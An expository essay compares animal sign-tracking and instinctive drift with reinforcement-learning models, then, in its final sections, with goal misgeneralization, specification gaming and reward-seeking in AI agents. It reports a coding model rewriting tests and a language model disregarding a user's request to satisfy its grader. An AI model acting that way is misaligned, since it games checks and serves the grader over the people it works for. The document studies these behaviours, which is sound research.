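William Timberlake studied the form that the response takes. In an experiment published in 1975, which Arnet describes, Timberlake and an undergraduate, Douglas Grant, used a live rat on a platform to signal food to other rats. The hungry rats explored and sniffed the rat on the platform, as rats do with one another around food. If animals treat a signal for food as food, they should have gnawed or bitten it, and the experimenters stood by to intervene. Timberlake and Grant had predicted the result, which makes their explanation more convincing than one fitted to the behaviour afterwards.

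They proposed that pairing a cue with food activates a whole system of feeding behaviours, and that the kind of cue determines which of them the animal performs. A rat's feeding system includes searching, chasing, handling and chewing, along with social behaviour around food. A rat tends to sniff the cue if it is another rat, chew it if it is a small hard object, and chase it if it moves. Staddon and Simmelhag had suggested something similar in 1971. They thought the best available signal for food puts the animal into a state suited to feeding, and its surroundings then determine what it does. A chicken in that state pecks if there is something suitable to peck and scratches if there isn't.

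In 1982 Timberlake, with Glenda Wahl and Deborah King, applied the idea to misbehaviour. They filmed rats for which a moving ball bearing predicted food. According to Arnet, a rat would watch the rolling ball closely and chase it like prey, and once it caught the ball, it would investigate, handle and chew it. A learner that responded only to consequences would have ignored the ball as far as it could and collected the food as efficiently as possible. Timberlake, Wahl and King concluded that misbehaviour depends on both an association between the object and food and some resemblance between the object and the species' natural food. A ball bearing slightly resembles an insect, because it is small and moves away.

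This account explains the behaviour of the vending-machine chickens better than its rivals do. When the capsules lay still on the slide, they already came before food, and the birds just pecked them off. The pairing with food and the rewarded response stayed the same once the capsules began to roll, but the capsules now moved like something alive, and the birds began to grab and hammer them. The Brelands thought that chickens hammer things to break open seed pods or kill insects.

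Knowing that a token has been paired with food is therefore not enough to predict what an animal will do with it. The live rat, the rolling capsules and the nylon balls show that the object matters too. It is less certain how much of the behaviour depends on the pairing. Rats might chase a rolling ball to some extent even if it were never paired with food, and a full test would compare paired and unpaired balls, some rolling and some still. Boakes and colleagues' comparison with water is a partial test, and it shows that the same balls held the rats' attention longer when they earned food than when they earned water.

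Timberlake also thought that laboratory psychologists had so rarely seen their animals misbehave because researchers had designed their equipment around what each species does readily, with levers for rats to press and keys for pigeons to peck. In such equipment the animal's instincts support the trained response, so the researcher attributes the response entirely to the reward. Timberlake found, for example, that rats learn to run down a straight alley even without food at the end, and attributed this to their tendency to follow edges and trails. The Brelands' customers, by contrast, paid to see animals do unusual things with objects. The same reasoning might answer the question that Boakes and colleagues left open, if the animals in earlier studies had little inclination to eat, wash or chase the tokens.

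The theory's weakness is its flexibility. A rat has so many feeding behaviours that an observer can find one to match almost anything it does with a token. The theory makes a firm prediction only if the researcher works out beforehand which behaviour a particular object should trigger, based on how the species feeds in the wild.

### Reinforcement as selection

Behaviour systems explain where rooting and chewing come from. Staddon and Simmelhag offered a more general account of why reward doesn't eliminate them. Skinner had compared operant conditioning to a sculptor shaping clay, with reward building new behaviour from small, undirected variations. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this overstated the role of reward. They modelled learning on Darwinian evolution, with one process that produces behaviours and a second in which reward selects among them.

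The sources of behaviour they list include habits from similar past situations, responses to cues that predict food, exploration, and actions typical of the species, such as the tendency of many birds to peck at bright objects. These sources continue to produce behaviour during training. In their view, reward doesn't create behaviours but only eliminates those less closely tied to food than their competitors are. The more rewards have depended on a particular response, the more selection shapes the final behaviour, and the less that behaviour reflects what the animal was likely to do anyway.

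For a pig, this means that every coin prompts some rooting, because the coin predicts food and pigs root for food. Rooting also slows the trip and delays the food, which discourages rooting. Drift happens when the coin prompts rooting faster than the delays eliminate it. As the pig becomes more skilled, the coin becomes a better predictor of food, so it prompts more rooting just when a trainer would expect the pig to do the task reliably.

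Staddon and Simmelhag described their proposal as too primitive to count as a theory, and admitted that its central claim is close to a definition. A researcher sees only that one behaviour comes to dominate, which would happen whether reward strengthened that behaviour or eliminated the others. The account also gives no rates. It explains how rooting could grow while rewards continue, but it can't predict that a pig will spend 10 minutes on four coins, or that four out of five chickens will learn to work the vending machine.

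Staddon and Simmelhag's comparison with evolution also led them to a second way in which old behaviour can return. Darwin had noticed that ancestral traits sometimes reappear in domesticated plants and animals when the conditions of life change. Staddon and Simmelhag expected something similar when a trainer stops giving food. Selection then relaxes, behaviour becomes more variable, and responses that the animal learned earlier and later dropped should come back. They had often seen this while training pigeons that already knew several responses, but apart from clinical accounts of regression in people, they could find only one published report of it, in porpoises. This kind of relapse differs from instinctive drift because it begins only when the reward stops and because it brings back trained responses, whereas nobody had taught the Brelands' pigs to root.

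## What must be added to temporal-difference learning to reproduce these behaviours

Staddon and Simmelhag described a competition between old responses and reward but gave no rates. Later researchers wrote equations for a similar competition, which let us calculate how much food a learner should lose and find which component causes the loss.

### An ordinary learner stops pecking

In Dayan and colleagues' two-action example, withholding a peck brings food worth 1 and pecking brings nothing. The learner keeps three estimates, all starting at 0: the value v of the lit key, the value W of withholding and the value K of pecking. After every trial, the temporal-difference rule updates v and the estimate for the action the learner took.

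The learner withholds with probability

p = σ(μ(W − K))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and μ is again the sharpness of choice. At the start W and K are equal, so p is 0.5. Suppose μ is 5 and the learning rate is 0.2. After the learner withholds five times, W is 0.67 and p is 0.97. Eventually W approaches 1 while K stays at 0, and the learner pecks only about once in 150 trials. A learner that begins with a strong habit of pecking also gives it up, because ten lost meals bring K down from 1 to 0.11.

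The value of the lit key, v, has no effect on this choice. If each action's score is its advantage (its own value minus v), subtracting v lowers both scores equally and doesn't change which is higher.

### A push toward pecking that grows with expected food

Dayan and colleagues add a Pavlovian bias, a built-in push toward one response that grows with predicted reward, whatever that response brings about. They give the bias a weight ω between 0 and 1 and the learned advantages the remaining weight:

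- score for withholding = (1 − ω)(W − v)
- score for pecking = (1 − ω)(K − v) + ωv

The last term breaks the symmetry, because only pecking receives it. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

p = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(W − K) − ωv])

Once learning has settled, W is 1 and K is 0. Food arrives on exactly those trials when the bird withholds, so v equals p. The probability of withholding must therefore satisfy

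p = σ(μ[(1 − ω) − ωp])

Because p is on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8 it becomes p = σ(1 − 4p). Substituting p = 0.5 on the right gives 0.27, which is too low, and substituting p = 0.3 gives 0.45, which is too high. The two sides agree at about p = 0.38.

| Weight of the bias, ω | Probability of withholding, p | Share of food lost |
|---|---|---|
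| 0 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.24 | 76% |

These values use μ = 5, but the middle row holds for any μ because the bracket is 0 when ω is 2/3 and p is 0.5. Sharper choice doesn't help a strongly biased learner withhold. At ω = 0.8, raising μ from 5 to 20 lowers withholding from 0.38 to 0.30.

Most pigeons in the experiments of 1969 and 1972 lost between a tenth and two-thirds of their food, which corresponds to a weight ω between about 0.3 and 0.85 when μ = 5. This agreement is weak evidence for the model, because ω can be chosen to fit the data.

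Schwartz and Williams's experiment is a better check, although the model was not built for it. It compared a red key that cancelled food when pecked with a white key that predicted food equally well but could be pecked without losing it. For the white key, W and K are equal, so only the bias influences pecking. If ω is 0.8 and both keys have a value of 0.38, the equation predicts pecking on 62 percent of red trials and 82 percent of white ones. Real pigeons also pecked the red key less but did not stop. With no bias, the model would almost never peck the red key, and with ω = 1 it would peck both keys equally, so the result is evidence against both extremes.

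The same bias can help an animal. If food depends on pecking, a learner with ω = 0.8 eventually pecks on about 99 percent of trials, and it reaches that rate sooner because the bias favours pecking more strongly as the light gains value. Dayan and colleagues use this to explain why autoshaping produces reliable pecking faster than rewarding only the pecks. They expect ω to be fairly high in nature, where approaching a sign of food usually helps an animal get the food.

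### Why the bias persists and what limits it

Lost meals do not correct the learner in this model because its estimates are already right. It values withholding at 1 and pecking at 0. It pecks because of the term ωv, which a lost meal reduces only by lowering v. As soon as the bird withholds and gets food, v rises again, and nothing in the equations records that the push toward pecking did harm.

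In omission training, a learner with ω = 0.8 pecks on 62 percent of trials. Lost meals make the light a weaker signal of food, which lowers v and weakens the push to peck. If v stayed at 1 however often the bird pecked, the same learner would peck on 95 percent of trials. Even a learner with ω = 1, which ignores consequences entirely, refrains from pecking on about a quarter of trials.

When a signal predicts something bad, the feedback runs the other way. Suppose the light predicts a shock worth −1 and a peck cancels it. The light's value is negative, so the bias works against pecking. The bird then receives more shocks, which lower the value further. With μ = 5 and ω = 0.8, the bird fails to peck on 94 percent of trials at equilibrium. This fits Schwartz's finding that pigeons did not peck to cancel a shock. The extension is less secure than the original model, however. Dayan and colleagues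 point out that threats can produce withdrawal, freezing or even attack, so it is harder to say in advance which response the bias should favour. They cite squirrel monkeys that bit a restraining leash more when the experimenters punished biting.

The bias is permanent only if ω is fixed. Dayan and colleagues suggest that evolution may largely determine ω, but that it might also change as an animal learns how well its Pavlovian responses work in a particular place. Some pigeons went on pecking for more than 1,000 omission trials, so any such learning in those birds must be slow or incomplete.

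They also apply the idea to movement through space. In a simulated maze of 8 by 12 squares, an agent's goal is food just inside a fence, while a light that has previously signalled food shines elsewhere. The agent goes to the food when the weight ω is small, and to the light from almost anywhere when ω is large. At intermediate weights, it may go to the light if it starts nearby but pass it if it starts farther away.

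The Pavlovian and instrumental influences need not have different goals. An animal may press a lever to turn on a light and then approach it, valuing the light in both cases. The Pavlovian influence differs in having a small, rigid set of responses, mostly approach and withdrawal. This rigidity can keep an animal from reaching its goal. When Wolfgang Köhler released dogs far from food that lay behind a fence, they ran around the fence, but when he released them close to the food, they ran straight at it and failed to reach it.

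### Values attached to objects

The two-action model specifies in advance that pecking is the favoured response, but not which object to peck. It has a single value v for the whole situation, so it cannot explain a preference for one lit key over another. It also does not cover rats that choose between a lever and a food cup.

*Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes a model that attaches values to objects rather than to whole situations. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would give one value to the situation in which the lever is out, the cup is empty and the rat stands between them. The paper's model gives the lever and the cup separate values, and uses the same value wherever the object appears. When the rat acts on an object, the prediction error changes only that object's value.

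The cup is always there, so the rat visits it between trials and finds nothing, and the cup loses some of the value it gained at the last meal. The lever appears only before food, so it doesn't lose value this way. The model multiplies the cup's value by (1 − u) after each trial rather than simulating each visit, and u is larger when the wait between trials is longer.

A second, model-based part of the model plans the quickest route to the food. Going to the lever first adds a step, so the planner favours the cup. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* sets out how the two parts combine:

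score of an action = (1 − ω) × planning advantage + ω × value of the object

The planning advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. Here ω weights the object values, much as it does in the two-action model. The rat then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(score/τ), so a smaller τ makes it choose the highest-scoring action more often.

Suppose each step of delay multiplies the food's value by 0.8. The cup route takes two steps, so it is worth 0.64, and the lever route takes three, so it is worth 0.512. The lever's planning advantage is then −0.128. Let the lever's object value be 0.65, the cup's 0.2, and τ 0.15. If we leave out the option of wandering elsewhere, a rat with ω = 0.8 goes to the lever on about 90 percent of trials, and a rat with ω = 0.1 on about 38 percent. Both rats have learned the same facts about the lever and the food, and differ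 only in ω, the weight given to object values.

### What the object model reproduces in rats

The modellers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects candidate settings, to fit the model to how often rats approached the lever and the cup. With those settings unchanged, the model also reproduced results it had not been fitted to, including the different dopamine responses of sign-trackers and goal-trackers. It also matched the finding that blocking dopamine during training prevents rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. In the model, this happens because only the object values depend on prediction errors. The best fits used separate settings for each group of rats, but changing ω alone produced the main differences in approach and dopamine.

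A simpler model that combined the planner with an ordinary model-free learner did not produce sign-tracking at any setting. Both systems eventually learned the same values, which favoured the shorter route to the cup. Having two learning systems is therefore not enough, because one of them must also favour something other than the most efficient way to get food.

A version based on the model of Dayan and colleagues, with a bonus for approaching the lever, matched the rats' movements but not the dopamine recordings or the drug results. Behaviour in ordinary autoshaping doesn't distinguish these models, so the evidence for object values in rats is largely physiological.

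The object model also fails to reproduce some of the rats' behaviour. When experimenters injected a dopamine blocker into trained rats, sign-tracking fell from the first trial, whereas the simulated rats had to relearn before their behaviour changed. The simulated rats also went to the cup more often as they abandoned the lever, which real rats did not do. The model's choice rule always picks some action, so when one becomes less likely, the others must become more likely. Since the model doesn't represent continuous time, it also can't explain why rats reach their preferred object faster as training goes on.

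The model predicted that rats would goal-track more when the wait between trials was shorter. A shorter wait gives the rat fewer chances to find the cup empty, so the cup should keep more value and attract more visits. If the cup's value in the example above rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the rat with ω = 0.8 goes to the lever on 65 percent of trials instead of 90. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* reports that a later experiment by Lee and colleagues supported the prediction. The paper also notes that this result supports only half of the model, since object values would produce the effect without any planning. Earlier experiments had shown that short waits weaken sign-tracking, so that part of the prediction was less surprising.

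### The same model in pigeons

In the object model, an action directed at an object normally gets that object's value as a bonus. When Lesaint and colleagues applied the model to omission training, they gave no such bonus to refraining from a peck. Otherwise, staying near the key without pecking would be as attractive as pecking it. They justify this exception by citing experiments in which people found it hard to learn to hold back to earn a reward. So the object model, like the two-action model, assumes a preference for acting over not acting without explaining where it comes from.

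With a high ω the simulated pigeons lost almost half of the 50 meals available in each session. With a low ω they stopped pecking after a little exploration, like the pigeons of Sanabria and colleagues. Pecking also rose and fell over time, because each lost meal lowered the key's value and each meal received restored it.

The model clearly outperforms the two-action model when there is more than one key. When a harmless key lights up together with the food-cancelling one, the planner values approaching either key equally, so the object values decide. The harmless key gains the higher value, and if the experimenter swaps the keys, the values cross over within a few trials and the pecking shifts accordingly. A key that stays lit between trials loses value in the same way as the food cup, which explains why it attracts few pecks when a better signal is available.

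These results are weaker evidence than those in rats. The published pigeon data were not precise enough for automatic fitting, so Lesaint and colleagues tuned the model's eight parameters by hand, aiming only to match the general pattern. They did use one set of values for all the 1969 experiments they simulated, except for the single pigeon that learned to stop. But they acknowledge that an ordinary model-free learner could replace the planner without changing the results much, so the pigeon data don't show that pigeons plan.

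A change to the apparatus would provide a stricter test. If the feeder loses value because it is empty between trials, closing it off with a door between trials should make it more attractive when the key lights up. The pigeons should then go to the feeder more and lose less food. The two-action model does not predict this.

Both models also leave out the form of the response. They can determine how often a bird goes to a key but not whether it pecks as if eating or drinking. Gamzu and Schwam's omission training of four squirrel monkeys suggests that form matters. Only one monkey kept pressing the key for any length of time, and only in the early sessions, though the monkeys went on turning toward it. A monkey doesn't eat by pressing things, so the signal may have prompted some other response. Or all four may have been goal-trackers, as Lesaint and colleagues suggest. With so few animals,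 either explanation is possible.

### Why neither model produces slow drift

The Brelands' pigs did their task well for weeks before they began to root the coins. In the two-action model, the value of the cue and the values of the actions grow at the same rate, so a strong bias appears almost immediately. At ω = 0.8, the learner withholds half the time at first and then does worse, without ever performing well. The object model with a fixed ω has no mechanism for a long delay either.

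A delay could arise if the cue's value grew much more slowly than the animal learned the task. With ω = 0.8, a learner that already knows the results of its actions would withhold on 73 percent of trials while the cue's value was still near 0, falling to 38 percent as the value grew. But the growth would have to be extremely slow. If the cue took 1,000 meals to reach 90 percent of its final value, the learning rate would be 0.0023, about a hundredth of the rate in the example above. Pigeons learn to peck a lit key far faster than that.

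Dayan and colleagues suggest instead that the bias affects behaviour once actions become habitual. Early in training, an animal may choose an action by working out what it will lead to, so it can foresee the harm from rooting and avoid it. With practice, the animal comes to act from habit, using stored preferences without representing the outcome. A stored preference for carrying the coin then competes directly with a Pavlovian push toward rooting it, and the animal can end up rooting the coin instead of carrying it.

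In the equations, this would mean ω increasing during training. If it went from 0.2 to 0.8, withholding in the omission task would first rise toward 0.95 and later fall to 0.38.

This account of the timing is plausible, but the paper does not simulate it, and nobody had measured whether the Brelands' animals were acting from habit. The paper proposes testing it by disabling brain regions that support either habits or planning. If the account is right, animals that can't form habits should keep performing well. Another test is devaluation. Once a pig has begun to root its coins, making the food unpleasant should have little immediate effect on how readily it picks them up.

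### Artificial agents with a Pavlovian bias

An engineer can also add such a bias on purpose. In *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents*, Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) did this for four simulated agents that search a building for a radio beacon. Some cells of the 24-by-36 grid are gates, which lead to places with a clear line of sight to the beacon. In other cells, the agents lose their GPS signal and can no longer tell exactly where they are. The designers made the gates attractive and the areas without GPS repellent.

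*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) later gave a fuller version. Each agent learns the value of its actions in the ordinary way and separately learns a value for each location. If a move leads into a gate, the agent adds the size of the location's value to that move's score, and if it leads into an area without GPS, the agent subtracts the same amount. The bias has to be tied to particular moves because, as with the pigeon, a term that is equal for all actions cancels out.

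Over 40 simulated runs, agents with the bias learned to find the beacon sooner, on average, than agents without it. Agents that combined the bias with planning settled on a stable route fastest, after about 200 attempts. Planning agents without the bias also found the beacon, but their routes skirted the edge of the area without GPS, while the biased agents turned away well before it.

These experiments show that a Pavlovian bias can speed up learning when it points the right way. The designers chose cues they knew were helpful and assumed that the agents had already learned what the cues meant. The agents also received a reward of 8 for entering a gate and a penalty of 8 for entering an area without GPS, so following the bias was rewarded in itself. A pigeon, by contrast, has to learn what its light means, and approaching the light earns it no reward.

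To reproduce the pigeon's problem, an experimenter would have to remove the reward for entering gates and put a gate where going through it delays the search. Shan and colleagues fix the strength of the bias, so training could not reduce it directly. Whether the agent kept going to the gate would depend on whether the bias outweighed the loss of reward it had learned to expect from the detour. Guidi and colleagues propose a different extension, in which teams combine agents that behave like sign-trackers with others that behave like goal-trackers. Such a team might explore well, but its sign-trackers would be most vulnerable to a misleading cue.

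### Whether classical and operant learning are separate processes

Both models treat misbehaviour as a conflict between two influences, described as classical and operant conditioning. Steven Byrnes, who explained the salt experiment by innate circuits that respond to learned predictions, objects to this division. He accepts that the distinction matters a great deal to an experimenter but doubts that it matters as much to the rat. In his account, a rat's plans, expectations and perceptions of sounds are all thoughts, and the same learning processes can attach predictions to any of them.

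Byrnes illustrates this with a 1960 experiment by Gonzalez and Diamond, in which rats first walked down a runway to an empty box at the end. The experimenters later placed the rats in the box with food in it, and the next time the rats were in the runway, they ran to the box. Running had never earned them food, so some psychologists concluded that a classical association between box and food had made them run. Byrnes thinks it simpler to say that the rats expected food at the end and went to get it. He considers the technical definition of operant behaviour at fault if it excludes this.

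His explanation works well for that experiment but less well for one by Logan, in which rats received food only if they took long enough to reach the end. The rats ran too fast on at least about half of the trials. Running fast because it expects food is sensible for a rat only until it has had a chance to learn that doing so loses the food, so calling the running goal-directed doesn't explain why it continues after that. A tendency to approach food that persists even when it loses the food would explain it, and so might difficulty in timing a delay.

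Byrnes keeps a division, but draws it between the brain's overall estimate of how well things are going and its narrower predictions of bodily events. Operant experiments mostly involve the overall estimate and classical experiments the narrower predictions, though the match is imperfect. For example, a prediction of salt can make a salt-deprived rat eager to carry out whatever plan it has in mind, including pressing a lever.

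The history of the object model supports his complaint about the labels. In the rat study, food came whatever the animal did, so both parts of the model could count as forms of classical conditioning. When Lesaint and colleagues applied almost the same equations to pigeons, they assigned the object values to classical conditioning and the planner to operant conditioning. They add that the brain might use different planners in the two cases, and that both kinds of conditioning can involve planning and stored values.

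Even with the labels changed, something must be added to ordinary value learning, because an ordinary value learner stops pecking in omission training. Dayan and colleagues take the animals' persistent pecking as evidence that Pavlovian responding is formally independent of operant responding. It is safer to conclude only that some tendency to approach or peck grows with expected food, and that losing the food doesn't train it away. That tendency could belong to a separate learning system, or it could be an innate reaction to predictions that a single system learns.

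## Whether reward-trained agents pursue proxies as animals pursue signals

An ordinary value learner stops pecking when pecking cancels its food. But some reward-trained agents ignore the thing that earned the reward and pursue something that used to accompany that thing, which looks rather like sign-tracking. How far the resemblance goes depends on how much reward the agent lost through this pursuit during training.

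### Coins, corners and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Most of the agents were neural networks that took only the screen of a simple video game as input and learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method.

In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, because it had learned to move right. The coin did have a little influence, since agents missed it somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

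The researchers also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further.

In a maze game, an agent had to find a piece of cheese that always lay in the upper right corner. It later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. They were somewhat surprised that agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The corner was now an imperfect proxy, but an agent that headed for it would still end up near the cheese and lose only a few steps.

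The keys-and-chests task looks most like sign-tracking. The agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Some spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

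A key came before reward in training, as a light comes before grain for a pigeon, and the temporal-difference rule would give the key value for that reason. But the agent had to pick up keys to earn anything, whereas a pigeon gets its grain without pecking the light, so operant learning alone could explain the agent's habit. Collecting extra keys also lost the agent little reward, unless it got stuck chasing the pictures. Otherwise, the extra keys delayed the last chest, which mattered only because later rewards count for less.

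Langosco and colleagues found a mismatch between the CoinRun agent's critic and its policy. Across 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not the coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were still highest just left of the wall, where the coin had always been. But the agent ran through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

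The agent ran past the place its critic valued most, which is almost the opposite of what a sign-tracking rat does when it approaches an object that has gained value. In PPO, the critic guides the actor's learning but does not choose its actions, so a high value cannot directly attract a trained agent.

### How an earlier goal survives later training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) extended this work to 298 agents. Each agent learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and many then had a second stage of training with a different object. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the right object and −0.1 for every other step. The researchers then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which one each agent reached first.

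The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For the 108 agents trained without irrelevant objects in the maze, a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Goals from the first stage still influenced agents after the second.

To explain this, Brown and Young built a small model, partly inspired by Rescorla's work on associative learning. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises that sum toward a fixed target and divides the increase among the features. Suppose the target is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained on red crosses learns a value of 2 for red and 2 for the cross shape. If it then trains on red rings, red already supplies 2, so training adds only 2 more, split equally, which brings red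 to 3 and the ring shape to 1.

If the agent had trained on red rings alone, the ring shape would have reached 2. The old feature left less for the new one to gain, much as an established cue does in Kamin's blocking effect. The real agents also valued the new feature much less when both goals shared a feature.

The cross shape keeps its value of 2 because the second stage contains no crosses. A red cross is therefore worth 5 to this agent and a red ring 4. If both appeared in a maze, the agent would choose the red cross, its old goal, about 73 percent of the time under the model's choice rule.

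The old goal persists here because keeping it does not reduce the agent's reward. If red crosses also appeared in the second-stage mazes and earned no reward, the same equations would lower their value. Brown and Young trained 190 of their agents on sequences that included such distracting objects, and a model fitted only to the other agents predicted these agents' choices reasonably well. However, the researchers trained only one agent on each sequence and used a single network design. A version of the model that ignored the order of the stages predicted choices almost as well, so the order probably explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

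### What the proxy costs during training

In specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and omission training, the learner pursues something other than what the designer or experimenter intended. The three differ in how this pursuit affects reward while the learner can still change.

| Case | Effect of the pursuit on reward during training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Raises it | A coding model rewrites the tests |
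| Goal misgeneralization | Little or none | An agent runs to the end of the level, where the coin always is |
| Omission training | Lowers it | A pigeon pecks a lit key and loses its grain |

A reward-trained agent can show specification gaming or goal misgeneralization without any Pavlovian tendency. In specification gaming, reward directly strengthens the unwanted behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, the proxy and the intended goal earn the same reward during training, so the agent learns whichever is easier for it. Only omission training, in which pursuing a cue loses the agent reward, tests the prediction from sign-tracking that the agent will keep pursuing the cue anyway.

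The policy-gradient rule implies that an ordinary agent will stop pursuing the cue. Suppose that pursuing the cue earns 0, leaving it alone earns 1, and the agent pursues it with probability p. Each time the agent leaves the cue alone, which happens on a share 1 − p of trials, the update raises the score for leaving by αp and lowers the score for pursuing by αp. On average, the gap between the scores therefore moves by 2αp(1 − p) per trial, always in favour of leaving. Pursuit keeps getting rarer, and nothing in the rule makes it level off.

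*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this case, in which an agent learned to find cheese in a maze. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random. It then learned to go straight to the top-left region, which got it the cheese only when the cheese lay on the way. With further training, it learned to go directly to the cheese. Its early attraction to the corner faded, whereas a sign-tracking rat's attraction to its lever grows with training.

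The CoinRun result agrees with this. With the coin out of place in 2 percent of levels, an agent that always ran past it would lose at most 2 percent of its reward, yet that small loss was enough to change what most agents learned. Most pigeons in the early omission experiments kept pecking even though they lost a much larger share of their food. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they train for far longer than any pigeon. Brown and Young, for example, trained theirs for 3 million steps in each stage.

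Language models trained with GRPO should, in much the same way, drop a habit that lowers reward. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training changes a behaviour's log-weight in proportion to the share of answers that show it multiplied by their average advantage. A behaviour that lowers reward has a negative average advantage, so it becomes less common, but it fades more slowly as it gets rarer. For the same average advantage, the change is fifty times smaller when 1 percent of answers show the behaviour than when half do.

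*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside a model. The researchers trained the model with GRPO on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. Features that initially accompanied correct answers tended to strengthen, and those that accompanied wrong answers tended to weaken. The changes were accurately described by the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. A feature can therefore strengthen merely because it accompanies success, as a proxy does, but the same equation implies that it will weaken once the correlation turns negative.

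None of these experiments first trained an agent to pursue a cue and then withheld reward when it did. In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the exceptions were part of training from the beginning. A simple test would be to train an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then move the coin in every level and continue training. Under the learning rules, the agent should lose reward for a while and then recover.

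### When a costly proxy could survive

The agent has to leave the cue alone sometimes to learn that doing so is rewarded. With a learning rate of 0.2, an agent that starts by pursuing the cue 90 percent of the time needs roughly 40 trials to fall to half. One that starts at 99 percent needs about 300, and one that starts at 99.99 percent needs about 30,000. In practice, training might end before the last agent changed. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which policies are evaluated by reward. In a toy model from Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, an agent's initial strategies also affect what it learns, because strategies that are already common are reinforced more often.

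However, poor exploration does not explain why the pigeons keep pecking. A bird that loses half its food by pecking has held back on the other half of trials and eaten each time, so it has repeatedly experienced the results of both pecking and not pecking.

A costly proxy can also survive if the designer pays the agent a bonus for reaching the cue. Engineers often add such bonuses to speed up learning when the real reward is rare. In 1999 the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. They gave each situation *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, and considered a bonus for each move from *s* to *s′* of

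F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding this bonus never changes which policy is best, and that any bonus that cannot be written in this form changes the best policy in some environment.

To see why, suppose an agent can step from a start square to a cue square, and from there either to food, which is worth 1 and ends the trial, or back to the start. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Without a bonus, an agent on the cue square gets a return of 1 by eating and 0 by looping between the two squares forever.

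Now suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.3 each time the agent enters the cue square. An agent on that square can step back, return a step later for another 0.3, and repeat. The total is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.9³ × 0.3 + …, which equals 0.3 × 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.42. This is more than the food is worth, so the best policy is to keep returning to the cue forever and never eat. Any bonus above about 0.21 has this effect.

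With the safe form, the designer could set the cue square's potential at 0.3 and the other potentials at 0. Stepping onto the cue square then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and leaving it gives −0.3. For an agent on the cue square, going back and forth forever is worth −0.3 and eating is worth 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so eating is still better by exactly 1, as before. This holds on any route because the potentials along the way cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting square, which is the same for every policy.

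If Φ is the value function V, adding the safe bonus F to the reward r gives the temporal-difference error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which a critic sends to its actor. A cue's learned value therefore behaves like a safe bonus. The agent gains it on reaching the cue and loses it on leaving, so a valuable cue can speed up learning without becoming an end in itself. A fixed reward for reaching the cue, like the one Shan and colleagues' simulated agents received for entering gates, lacks this safeguard.

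The remaining possibility is a fixed bias in how the agent chooses, like the Pavlovian term that Dayan and colleagues added to their model pigeon. In that model, learned values can't exceed the value of the food, so a strong enough bias toward pecking always has an effect. A policy-gradient agent's scores have no such limit. If an engineer added a constant of 5 to the score for pursuing the cue, training would keep widening the gap in favour of leaving the cue until it outweighed the constant. To last, the bias would have to be part of what the training optimises, for example as a penalty for moving away from the agent's original behaviour. Some developers use such a penalty when they train language models.

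An artificial agent that explores normally should keep pursuing a cue as the pigeon does only if a designer has built in a bias towards the cue that learning can't offset.

### Language models that follow the grader

A language model can use the process that grades it as a proxy, though no maze agent had any concept of such a process. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Some of the models they studied put this into words. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model explicitly disregarded the user's request.

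Such transcripts are a poor measure, because a model can take its grader into account without writing that it is doing so. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They further trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and internal memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another; these preferences were swapped in the second copy's documents. If each copy wrote code in the style that its own documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader.

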